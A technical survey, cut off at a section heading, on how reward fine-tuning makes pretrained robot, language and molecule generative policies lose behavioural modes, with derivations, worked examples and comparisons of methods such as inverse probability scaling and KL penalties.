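# Loss of behavioural modes when pretrained generative policies are fine-tuned on reward, and methods for keeping them

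## Generative policies, behavioural modes and how their loss is measured

Robots that learn from human demonstrations often pick up more than one way of doing a task. An arm that has to touch a target behind an obstacle may pass the obstacle on the left in some attempts and on the right in others, because the people who taught it did both. Copying alone often leaves such a robot unreliable, so engineers train it further on a reward for touching the target. The arm then succeeds far more often, but it may lose one of its routes and pass on the left every time.

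Researchers call this loss "mode collapse". Most of the direct evidence comes from simulated robots, though the same problem arises in language models, molecule generators and driving planners.

### From noise to actions

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Given a state $s$, such as the positions of a robot arm and an obstacle, it assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each possible action $a$. In imitation learning, engineers record demonstrations and fit the policy to the demonstrators' actions. A network that outputs a single action and is trained to minimise squared error can fail when demonstrators differ, because it learns the average of their actions. If half of them steer left around the obstacle and half steer right, the average action steers the arm into the obstacle.

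A generative policy takes random noise $w$ as a second input, so that the same state can lead to different actions: $\pi(a \mid s, w)$. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, built such a policy from diffusion, a technique best known from image generation. In training they add noise to a demonstrated sequence of actions and teach a network to predict that noise. To act, the policy starts from pure noise $a^K \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$ and removes a little of it at each of $K$ steps. Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, write one step as

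$$a^{k-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_k(a^k, \varepsilon_\theta(a^k, k, s)),\ \sigma_k^2 I\big).$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise, $\mu_k$ is a fixed formula that removes part of that noise, and $\sigma_k$ sets how much fresh noise is added. The result $a^0$ is usually a chunk of several consecutive actions, which the robot carries out before the policy computes the next chunk. Different starting noise can lead to different actions, such as going left or going right.

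Flow policies also turn noise into actions, using a velocity field. The network gives a direction and speed at every point between noise and action, and the policy follows these in steps from a noise sample to a finished action chunk. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (Yardımcı and Çoğurcu, 2026) uses ten steps in a robot model with 450 million parameters. If no noise is added along the way, the starting sample alone determines the action.

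A generative policy that can represent several behaviours may still favour one of them after training. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies to turn a T-shaped block through 180 degrees, which works equally well clockwise and anticlockwise. They put every demonstration into the training batch together with its mirror image. All ten trained policies still favoured one direction, using it in 97.6% of attempts on average, and eight never used the other direction in 50 attempts.

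A denoiser that they computed directly from the demonstrations produced both directions about equally, so diffusion itself was not at fault. They trace the fault to the random pairing of noise with actions in training. Noisy versions of clockwise and anticlockwise pushes overlap, the network's best answer in the overlap is again an average, and it never learns to separate the two sharply enough. When they paired each action chunk with nearby noise instead, the share of the rarer mode rose by a factor of between 6 and 14.6 on three two-mode tasks. Experimenters studying reward training therefore have to count the modes before they introduce the reward, or they may blame it for a loss that imitation had already caused.

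### Training on reward

Demonstrations are often imperfect and cover only some of the conditions that a robot will meet, which is why Ren and colleagues and others continue with reinforcement learning. The robot tries the task, receives a reward $r$ at each step, and training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

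where the discount $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reward fine-tuning means this kind of training applied to a policy that already exists. Nothing in $J$ depends on how many ways the robot has of earning its reward. If left and right pay the same, a policy that always goes left has the same return as one that splits evenly.

Policy-gradient methods raise $J$ by making an action more likely when it turned out better than expected and less likely when it turned out worse:

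$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat{A}_t\Big].$$

The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated difference between what followed the action and what the policy normally achieves from that state.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one of two versions that recur in the literature on mode loss. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which takes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and removes any gain from pushing that ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. The band is relative to the policy just before each round of updates, so the policy can still move far from where it began over many rounds.

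*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and sets each answer's advantage to its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The group mean replaces the estimate of expected reward that PPO gets from a separate network.

### Modes belong to whole trajectories

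A behavioural mode is one of several distinct ways of acting, such as passing an obstacle on the left. A policy with several modes is called multimodal, which here does not refer to combining text and images. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues, 2026) defines modes over trajectories, where a trajectory $\tau$ is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. Each mode has a label $z$, which stays fixed throughout the episode. At each step, the policy chooses an action based on the current state and the label. The trajectories produced under one label follow that mode's distribution, $p(\tau \mid z)$.

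Varied actions need not produce varied trajectories, so looking at single actions is simpler but does not reliably show whether a policy has several behavioural modes. Longhini and colleagues give the example of an arm with more joints than it needs, which can move its joints in many ways while the hand follows nearly the same path. Chi and colleagues point out that a policy which draws every action independently may move left at one moment and right at the next, so that the arm jitters between two good routes without settling on either. Predicting actions in chunks helps reduce this jitter. Being well to the left of the obstacle also helps, because the demonstrations mostly continue left from there.

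For the same reason, a mode is not just a value of the noise. The policy draws new noise for every chunk, and a route round an obstacle spans many chunks. Longhini and colleagues therefore look for variety in the states the robot visits, using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

The number of modes a policy is found to have lost depends on which differences in behaviour researchers count as separate modes. Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, list the behaviours in advance for each task in their D3IL benchmark. Their Avoiding task, in which an arm crosses a table with six obstacles, has 24 routes. Their Aligning task has two modes, because the robot can push a hollow box from outside or from inside. Li, Krohn and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multimodal Behaviors from Scratch with Diffusion Policy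 Gradient*, let an algorithm find the modes by grouping successful trajectories that lie close together. They measure closeness by position only, and acknowledge that two gaits that carry a walking robot along the same path would fall into one group.

### Two meanings of "collapse"

Robotics papers also use "collapse" for a fall in task performance, which is different from losing behavioural modes. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu call a task collapsed when its success rate drops below half of what it was before fine-tuning. At least one of their seven tasks collapsed in two of three runs with a fixed amount of exploration noise, and in all three runs with a learned amount. *FlowEval* (2026) also uses the word for worse task performance, reporting "performance collapse" in 5 of 17 training runs of a robot model called GR00T-N1.5 with 500 demonstrations.

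Mode collapse can happen while a robot's success rate rises. In Longhini and colleagues' version of the 24-route obstacle task, ordinary fine-tuning raised the success rate to between 98% and 100%, but reduced the number of routes in reliable use from 20 to between one and six. A success curve would not reveal this loss, though it would reveal the failures that Yardımcı and Çoğurcu study, at least if each task is plotted separately.

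### Four measures

Longhini and colleagues compute four measures from 1,024 test episodes and average them over three training runs. For a task with $K$ known modes, let $\mathrm{SR}_i$ be the success rate in mode $i$, set to zero if the policy never uses that mode.

- The success rate, $\mathrm{SR}$, is the number of successful episodes divided by the number of all episodes.
- Mode-averaged success gives every mode the same weight, however often the policy uses it: $\mathrm{SR}_M = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathrm{SR}_i$.
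- Mode coverage at 80% is the share of modes in which the policy succeeds at least 80% of the time: $\mathrm{mc@80} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{SR}_i \ge 0.8\}$. The formula gives a fraction, but the results appear as counts, such as 2 of 4. Averaging over runs explains entries like 2.33 of 4.
- The entropy of mode use shows how evenly episodes spread over the modes. With $p_i$ as the share of all episodes that fall in mode $i$, successful or not, it is $H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$.

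The entropy formula needs a correction before its scores can be interpreted. Longhini and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithm, and their results don't fit the natural logarithm, which readers would normally assume. It would give $\ln 2 = 0.69$ for two evenly used modes and $\ln 4 = 1.39$ for four, but scores on their two-mode tasks reach 1.00. Base 2 would allow scores up to 2.00 with four modes, but scores in the main four-mode results stop at 1.00.

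The explanation is in D3IL, which they say they follow. Jia and colleagues take the logarithm to the base of the number of behaviours, so that the score always runs from 0 to 1. The reported values must therefore be

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_K p_i = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i,$$

where a mode that the policy never uses contributes zero. The same score means different things in different tasks. A policy that uses two modes evenly scores 1.00 if the task has two, but only 0.22 if it has 24.

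An invented example shows how the four measures can give different results. A robot makes 100 attempts to pass an obstacle and has two modes, passing on the left and passing on the right.

| What happens in 100 episodes | Success rate | Mode-averaged success | Modes covered at 80% | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 left, 50 right, all succeed | 100% | 100% | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| 100 left, all succeed | 100% | 50% | 1 of 2 | 0.00 |
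| 90 left, 10 right, all succeed | 100% | 100% | 2 of 2 | 0.47 |
| 50 left, 50 right, 5 succeed on each side | 10% | 10% | 0 of 2 | 1.00 |

The robot that always goes left has a 100% success rate. Its mode-averaged success is only $(100\% + 0\%)/2 = 50\%$, and its entropy is zero because every episode falls in one mode. The robot that goes left 90 times can still take both routes, and only the entropy reflects how rarely it takes one of them.

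In the last row, the robot sets off left and right equally often, so its entropy is at the maximum, but it almost never succeeds because it nearly always hits the obstacle. The policy for Longhini and colleagues' own two-sided obstacle task had a similar problem before fine-tuning, with an entropy of 0.99 and success in only 32% of episodes. High entropy is a good result only when mode-averaged success or coverage is also high.

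Jia and colleagues also compute the entropy separately for each starting state $s_0$ and average the results, $\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[H(\pi(\beta \mid s_0))]$, where $\beta$ is the behaviour, because entropy pooled over all episodes can be misleading. For example, a robot that always goes left when it starts on the left and right when it starts on the right has high pooled entropy, although it has only one behaviour from each starting position. Its average entropy per starting state is zero. Longhini and colleagues pool all episodes. Starting positions vary in some of their tasks, so part of the entropy they report could come from that variation and not from the policy having several behaviours from the same start.

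### When variety is worth keeping

The most obvious reason to keep more than one behavioural mode is that one may become unusable. Li and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to cross mazes by several paths, then added new obstacles. A simple planner switched the ant to another mode whenever it had stood still for ten steps, and it succeeded much more often than policies with a single route, which tended to stay stuck until the episode ended. Zhang and colleagues make the same argument about changes to workspace limits or object positions, which can rule out one way of doing a task but leave another usable.

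Variety also helps during training. In one of Li and colleagues' mazes, an easy goal gives less reward than a distant one. The comparison methods often converged on the easy goal, while the method that kept searching for further solutions found both. Because that method also labels each mode separately, a person or a planner can choose which one the robot uses.

Sometimes one mode is clearly better or safer, and losing the others matters little. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a navigation policy's paths around obstacles became tightly bunched after reward fine-tuning, while its success rate in unfamiliar scenes rose from 52.0% to 58.7%. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometric Entropy* that more varied path shapes in the demonstrations at first made imitation more robust but, past a certain point, lowered success because the robot's strategy became ambiguous. For a large pretrained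 robot model, more variety of this kind lowered success almost from the start.

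## A choice among a few outcomes: why reward training favours what is already likely

Expected return doesn't depend on how many equally good routes a robot uses. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, make the same point about language models that earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every policy that gives only correct answers is optimal, including one that gives the same answer every time. Maximising expected return therefore doesn't require mode collapse. The cause must be how training reaches an optimum, and a problem with three outcomes is enough to show this.

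### The rate at which one outcome pulls ahead

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a policy that makes a single choice among $K$ outcomes, where outcome $i$ pays $r_i$. The policy has one adjustable number $z_i$, called a logit, for each outcome. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}, \qquad J = \sum_k p_k r_k.$$

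The advantage of an outcome is its reward minus the current average, $a_i = r_i - \sum_k p_k r_k$. Gradient ascent changes each logit at a rate equal to its effect on $J$. Raising $z_i$ makes outcome $i$ more likely and every other outcome less likely, and the calculus gives

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i r_i - p_i \sum_k p_k r_k = p_i a_i.$$

Two outcomes share the same denominator, so the logarithm of their ratio is just $z_i - z_j$. Its rate of change is

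$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

Each outcome's advantage is multiplied by that outcome's probability, because the policy learns about an outcome only when it samples it. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more probable one gets the larger update, and the ratio between their probabilities grows.

The initial preference can arise simply because one outcome can be reached in more ways. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training, but by the end nearly all its attempts went to the end point with 35 paths.

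### Two successes and a failure

Suppose a policy passes an obstacle on the left with probability 0.3, passes on the right with probability 0.2 and hits it with probability 0.5. Either success pays 1 and a collision pays 0. The average reward equals the total success rate $S$, which starts at 0.5, so both successes have advantage $1 - S$ and

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = (p_1 - p_2)(1 - S).$$

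At the start this is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. To find where the split ends up, it helps to look for quantities that training leaves unchanged. One is $e^{-z_1} - e^{-z_2}$, because both terms fall at the same rate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}e^{-z_i} = -e^{-z_i}\,p_i\,(1 - S) = -\frac{1 - S}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The sum of the three logits is also constant, since the terms $p_i a_i$ add up to zero. Together the two constants fix the ratio $k = p_1/p_2$ at any level of success:

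$$\frac{(k-1)^3(k+1)}{k^2} = \frac{5}{36}\cdot\frac{S}{1-S}.$$

| Total success | Split between left and right | Probability of passing on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60:40 | 20% |
| 90% | 69:31 | 28% |
| 99% | 83:17 | 17% |
| 99.9% | 93:7 | 7% |
| 99.99% | 97:3 | 3% |

The right-hand route becomes more common at first, because both routes gain probability from the failures. It declines only later, when the success curve is almost flat. An engineer who stopped training at 90% success would have a policy that uses both routes, but continuing for the last percentage point would remove most of the right-hand route's probability and add very little success.

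### How fast, and how inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues' equation supports a weaker claim than the one they make. They describe the collapse as exponential and inevitable, and as independent of exploration, entropy regularisation and the optimisation algorithm.

The drift in the example contains the factor $1 - S$, so it slows down as failures disappear. Late in training, the failure rate falls roughly as one over the training time, and the ratio between the routes grows only as the square root of that time. Going from 99% to 99.9% success takes more than seven times as long as going from 50% to 99%. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when nearly every attempt succeeds. With large groups, this speeds up the late phase so that the ratio grows about in proportion to time, but the split between the routes at any given success rate is the same as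 without the division. The growth isn't exponential in either version, but it has no limit if training never ends, so "inevitable" is right for an unequal start and endless training.

If the two routes start exactly tied at 0.25, the drift is zero and gradient ascent keeps them equal. But real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, and a batch will usually contain more of one route than the other. Lochab and colleagues tested this with a small softmax policy that started uniform and had three correct outputs. GRPO amplified whichever correct output happened to be over-represented, and the policy collapsed onto an arbitrary one of the three. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this sampling noise to genetic drift, in which chance alone changes how common a gene is, and puts its typical size at one over the square root of the group size. Larger groups therefore make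 a tie last longer but don't prevent it from breaking.

Sampling also makes late losses hard to reverse. A route with a probability of 2.5% appears in only about one in three groups of 16 attempts, so the policy learns nothing about it from the other groups.

The choice of algorithm matters too. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, model training as a natural-gradient flow, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change and not by how much the logits change. In the three-outcome problem the probability multiplier then cancels:

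$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = r_i - r_j.$$

Equally good outcomes keep their original ratio, apart from sampling noise. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar reach the same conclusion for GRPO. In their framework, however, STaR, which retrains a language model on its own correct answers, ends up giving all the probability to one answer. DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, pulls the correct answers towards equal probability.

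The summary by Sinha and colleagues states that the log-ratio changes linearly with the difference in reward, which is true of the natural-gradient flow but not of the equation they prove. The word "exponential" seems to apply to the natural gradient, under which unequal rewards cause exponential divergence and equal rewards cause no drift. Ordinary gradient ascent produces gradual drift even when rewards are equal.

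The claim about entropy regularisation also fails in the three-outcome problem. Adding a bonus of $\tau$ times the policy's entropy moves the optimum to $p_i \propto e^{r_i/\tau}$, which gives equally rewarded outcomes equal probability but leaves some probability on failure. The bonus protects less well when an outcome takes many steps to reach, because the policy can vary its steps and still reach the same outcome. In the experiment with 35 and 7 paths, GRPO collapsed despite having an entropy bonus. A KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from its pretrained version, changes the optimum in a different way.

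### Discounting makes equal successes unequal

In robotics, two outcomes rarely have exactly equal returns, even when the task gives a reward of 1 for every success. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$ per step, a success after 40 steps is worth $0.99^{40} = 0.67$ at the start of the episode, and one after 50 steps is worth $0.99^{50} = 0.61$. A slightly longer route round the obstacle therefore has a return about 10% lower, although both routes count equally towards the success rate.

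Multiplying both values by the same number changes only the speed of training, so they can stand as 1 for the short route and 0.9 for the long one. With the starting probabilities of the earlier example, the drift towards the short route is now

$$0.3 \times 0.52 - 0.2 \times 0.42 = 0.072,$$

compared with 0.05 for equal rewards. The drift also no longer stops when failures vanish. At that point it equals $2 \times 0.1 \times p_1 p_2$, which stays positive as long as the policy still uses both routes. Expected return now has a single best policy, which always takes the short route.

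Training can still favour the more common route for a while when it is the worse one. If the long route starts with probability 0.4 and the short one with 0.1, the terms $p_i a_i$ are 0.176 and 0.054, so the long route's lead grows at first. Exact gradient ascent eventually reverses this, because the long route's advantage turns negative once failures are rare enough, but a real training run may have stopped sampling the short route by then.

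### Altering the advantage: a proposal from 2023

Attempts to change the update itself go back at least to *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn, 2023), a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum. TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn objected that PPO can keep reinforcing the same action without limit. If pizza gives a reward of 10 and cookies give 11, PPO ends up choosing cookies every time.

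They attributed the problem to the baseline in the advantage, the state value $v(s)$. They instead subtract $q(s,a)$, the estimated value of the action taken. In a one-step problem this leaves $r(a) - q(a)$, which shrinks to zero as the estimate becomes accurate, so each action receives a fixed total amount of reinforcement. In their example the policy settles at 27% pizza and 73% cookies.

The rule adds each action's reward to its original logit, so it would keep the 60:40 split between left and right exactly. With a reward of 1 for success, the success rate would stop rising at 73%. Reaching 99% would require a reward of about 4.6, so the scale of the reward determines how much the policy improves.

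TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn trained a very small language model to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. With PPO, the model immediately learned to alternate between cooperating and defecting, which was the best strategy. With the altered advantage, it kept a mixture of actions, but the mixture differed between trials, and the policy may have been drifting slowly towards choosing at random.

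A commenter replied that fluctuating value estimates do not cause mode collapse. The derivation above supports this, at least for one-step choices, because it uses the exact average reward as its baseline and the likelier outcome still becomes more likely relative to the others.

### Dividing the reward by the probability

Sinha and colleagues remove the multiplier directly. Their method, inverse probability scaling, replaces each reward with $r_i/p_i$ and treats the $p_i$ in the denominator as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. With $R = \sum_k r_k$, the logits then follow

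$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i R,$$

which is zero when $p_i = r_i/R$. Each outcome's probability ends up proportional to its reward, and Sinha and colleagues prove that the idealised dynamics converge to this point. Two equal successes go to 50:50 from any start. If they pay 1 and 0.9, they go to about 53:47.

In practice the policy's probabilities are unknown, so the method uses each outcome's share of the current group instead. Suppose a group of 16 attempts contains 8 successes on the left, 4 on the right and 4 collisions. Ordinary GRPO gives every success the same advantage, so the left route receives twice as much total reinforcement because it appears twice as often. The scaled version gives each success on the left a reward of $1/(8/16) = 2$ and each success on the right a reward of $1/(4/16) = 4$. The group mean is 2, so before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages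 are 0 for the left route, $+2$ for the right and $-2$ for collisions. The update moves probability from collisions to the rarer route.

This method is designed to accept less than the maximum reward. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and ten others have a reward of 0.1 each, the best outcome gets only half of the attempts. The method loses no reward when every success has a reward of 1 and every failure has a reward of 0.

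Sinha and colleagues tested the method on grids, reasoning puzzles and molecules. In the table, "standard training" refers to GRPO for the grids and puzzles, and to REINVENT, an established method, for the molecules.

| Task | Measure | Standard training | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 2 dimensions | Distance from target (lower is better) | 0.028 | 0.0030 |
| Grid, 4 dimensions | Distance from target (lower is better) | 0.00052 | 0.00037 |
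| Causal graphs | Valid answers recovered | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D block structures | Valid answers recovered | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | Valid answers recovered | 9.5% | 60.7% |
| Molecules, any synthesis route | Distinct molecules scoring above 0.80 | 5,695 | 7,371 |
| Molecules, any synthesis route | Distinct molecules scoring above 0.85 | 418 | 1,580 |
| Molecules, restricted reactions | Distinct molecules scoring above 0.80 | 1 | 1,478 |
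| Molecules, restricted reactions | Distinct molecules scoring above 0.85 | 0 | 20 |

On the hyper-grid, the policy starts in a corner and at each step either increases one coordinate or stops and collects the reward for its position. The two-dimensional grid has four equal peaks. GRPO settled on one of them, while the scaled version covered all four and cut the distance from the reward-proportional target by about 90%. On the four-dimensional grid, which has 16 peaks, the distance fell by only 29%.

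The puzzles come from HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each question has a known, finite set of valid answers. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a small language model, and measured what share of the valid answers its samples covered. The gains are large, but their size depends on two settings, the group size and a lower limit on the estimated probability. On causal graphs, the reported 43.9% is the best of 15 combinations of these settings. The others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%, all above GRPO's 16.0%. The comparison includes only trained models, so we can't tell from it how many answers the original model could give that GRPO then lost.

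The molecule experiments measured how many distinct high-scoring molecules were found within a fixed number of evaluations. The results show that the method searches more widely during training, which is useful in drug discovery, but they don't directly measure how evenly the final policy samples from its modes.

### Outcomes that never repeat

Inverse probability scaling estimates each outcome's probability by counting how often it occurs in a group, so it needs outcomes that repeat. If all 16 attempts in a group end differently, each has an estimated probability of 1/16. Every reward is then multiplied by the same factor, GRPO's normalisation cancels it, and the method reduces to plain GRPO. *MIPS* (Sandhu, Sinha and Liu, 2026) varied the grid size and the group size separately and found that counting worked on small grids but deteriorated on large ones, and that larger groups only postponed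 the failure. The same problem probably explains the small gain in four dimensions.

Their remedy estimates an outcome's probability from a single attempt. The probability of the path that the policy took is easy to compute, but many paths can lead to the same outcome. A second model therefore learns how likely each path is given where it ended, and dividing the first probability by the second gives the probability of the outcome:

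$$P(o) = \frac{P(\tau)}{P(\tau \mid o)}.$$

The policy then stayed close to the target on much larger grids. The method still assumes a finite set of outcomes, each built in discrete steps that never return to an earlier state, so it suits molecules better than robot arm movements.

Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, extend the idea to continuous outcomes, where two attempts hardly ever end in exactly the same way. They describe each outcome by a list of numbers $y_i$ and measure how crowded its neighbourhood is within the group:

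$$\rho_i = \sum_{j=1}^{G} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2}{2h^2}\right), \qquad \tilde r_i = \frac{r_i}{\rho_i}.$$

An attempt with no close neighbours keeps its full reward, while one in a tight cluster of ten keeps about a tenth. The width $h$ sets how close attempts must be to count as neighbours. If $h$ is very small, no attempt has neighbours, and if it is very large, all attempts are neighbours. In both cases the method again reduces to GRPO.

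The first test used a point that moves across a square with four equally rewarded peaks. GRPO put all its attempts on one peak. Density scaling put between 23.6% and 25.8% on each, averaged over five runs. Its mean reward was lower, at 4.59 against 6.96 for GRPO, because a policy that matches the whole reward landscape also spends time on the slopes, while GRPO stayed near the top of one peak.

In a second test, each of two language models rewrote prompts for a fixed image generator. One measure of the results was the Vendi score, roughly the effective number of different images. With a reward for both attractiveness and fidelity to the prompt, density scaling raised the score on everyday scenes from 8.8 to 13.0 for one of the two models, without changing measured fidelity. CADS, which changes only how the generator samples and needs no reward training, reached 12.9. With a reward for fidelity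 alone, the score rose from 9.5 to 20.1, but fidelity fell from 0.26 to 0.22, close to 0.20, the level at which an image stops earning any reward. Shekhawat and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to report by its diversity on validation prompts, which may exaggerate the gains.

Neither form of scaling transfers directly to the robots of the previous section. Sinha and colleagues note that their scaling does not apply to PPO with a learned value estimate, and that their analysis covers only rewards given at the end of an episode. Density scaling would also need a representation of trajectories that places passing on the left far from passing on the right, but keeps small variations of the same route close together.

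## Language and molecule models: what a penalty for leaving the pretrained model preserves

Developers of language models usually protect what a model learned in pretraining with a KL penalty. Molecule designers use the same safeguard to keep their generators producing chemically valid structures. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a pretrained model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a fine-tuned model $\pi$,

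$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $y$ is a complete output, such as an answer or a molecule. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Training then maximises

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty.

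### The best policy under the penalty

Collecting both terms into one sum gives

$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}} = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, G_\beta),$$

$$G_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and doesn't depend on $\pi$. Since a KL divergence is never negative, $J_\beta$ is highest when $\pi = G_\beta$. The best policy's probability for each output is therefore the pretrained probability multiplied by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ and divided by $Z$.

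Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the pretrained model as a prior, $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ as evidence and $G_\beta$ as the posterior. They argue that this explains why penalised training keeps a language model fluent and varied, while the optimum of plain reward maximisation contains only the highest-scoring outputs. This view also separates choosing a target distribution from training a network to match it, and modes can be lost at either step.

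The constant $Z$ cancels when two outputs are compared:

$$\frac{G_\beta(y_1)}{G_\beta(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the pretrained ratio survives exactly. Take again the robot that starts with probabilities of 0.3 for left, 0.2 for right and 0.5 for a collision:

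| $\beta$ | Total success | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 43.9% | 29.2% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 52.8% | 35.2% |
| 0.218 | 99.0% | 59.4% | 39.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 60.0% | 40.0% |

The split is 60:40 in every row. Gradient ascent without a penalty reached 83:17 by the time 99% of attempts succeeded. The penalty lowers the success rate somewhat, and *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the optimum is below 100% for every positive $\beta$. But with rewards of 0 and 1, the shortfall quickly becomes negligible as $\beta$ decreases.

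The penalty also keeps rare modes rare. If only 1% of the pretrained policy's successes pass on the right, the same is true of the best policy at any $\beta$. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves this for any number of equally good choices. The theorem is titled "Diversity Preservation" and its section "Diversity Never Improves", and both titles are accurate because the best policy keeps the pretrained proportions without making them more even.

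When $\beta$ is small, even a slight difference in reward can greatly change the relative probabilities of two outputs. With a gap of 0.01 and $\beta = 0.001$, the optimum multiplies the ratio of the better output's probability to the worse one's by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so a 60:40 preference for the slightly worse output becomes a preference of almost 15,000 to 1 for the better one. Discounting can create a reward gap between equally successful robot routes. If the short route is worth 1 and the long one 0.9, the optimum multiplies their ratio by 1.6 at $\beta = 0.218$, but by 22,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

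### Is the objective designed to collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude from this ratio that training often loses variety because it correctly optimizes the stated objective. In the version published at ICLR in 2026, they name a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers as two common settings in which the target concentrates on one high-reward region.

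The claim about equal rewards depends on the paper's definition of "multimodal", which requires every high-reward output to have a high probability. A target distribution that inherits the pretrained model's uneven probabilities over these outputs doesn't meet this definition. If mode collapse instead means losing modes that the pretrained model had, unequal rewards with a weak penalty cause it at the optimum, but equal rewards don't.

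One of GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments shows more collapse than the optimum can explain. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, for a random integer that is either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With ordinary penalised training, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the original model favoured, but some evidently settled on 2. The optimum favours 1 at every $\beta$, so the runs that settled on 2 never reached it.

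The unpenalised dynamics and the sampling noise described earlier are a likely cause, because a weak penalty does little to counteract them. In the robot example, when a policy that always succeeds gives up the right-hand route, its KL divergence rises by $\log(1/0.6) = 0.51$. At $\beta = 0.001$, that lowers the objective by only 0.0005.

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to insert errors into mathematical reasoning and another to detect them. They argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because $G_\beta(y)$ is positive whenever $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is positive. The proof is correct, but it shows only that every output the pretrained model can produce keeps some probability. The theorem allows that probability to be as low as 1 in 22,000, at which a test of 1,024 episodes would miss the output about 95% of the time.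 They also note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs as the penalty weakens.

A limit on the KL divergence doesn't guarantee coverage either. *ReFORM* (2026), a paper on flow policies, proves that a finite divergence keeps the new policy within the range of actions the old one could produce. The new policy may still drop most of that range.

By contrast, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that once the reward gap is large enough relative to $\beta$, the optimum gives almost all probability to one strategy. In their experiments, language models' accuracy fell suddenly late in training, with or without a KL penalty. The theorem requires a reward gap, so it doesn't by itself explain collapse among equally rewarded answers.

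### Reversing the divergence

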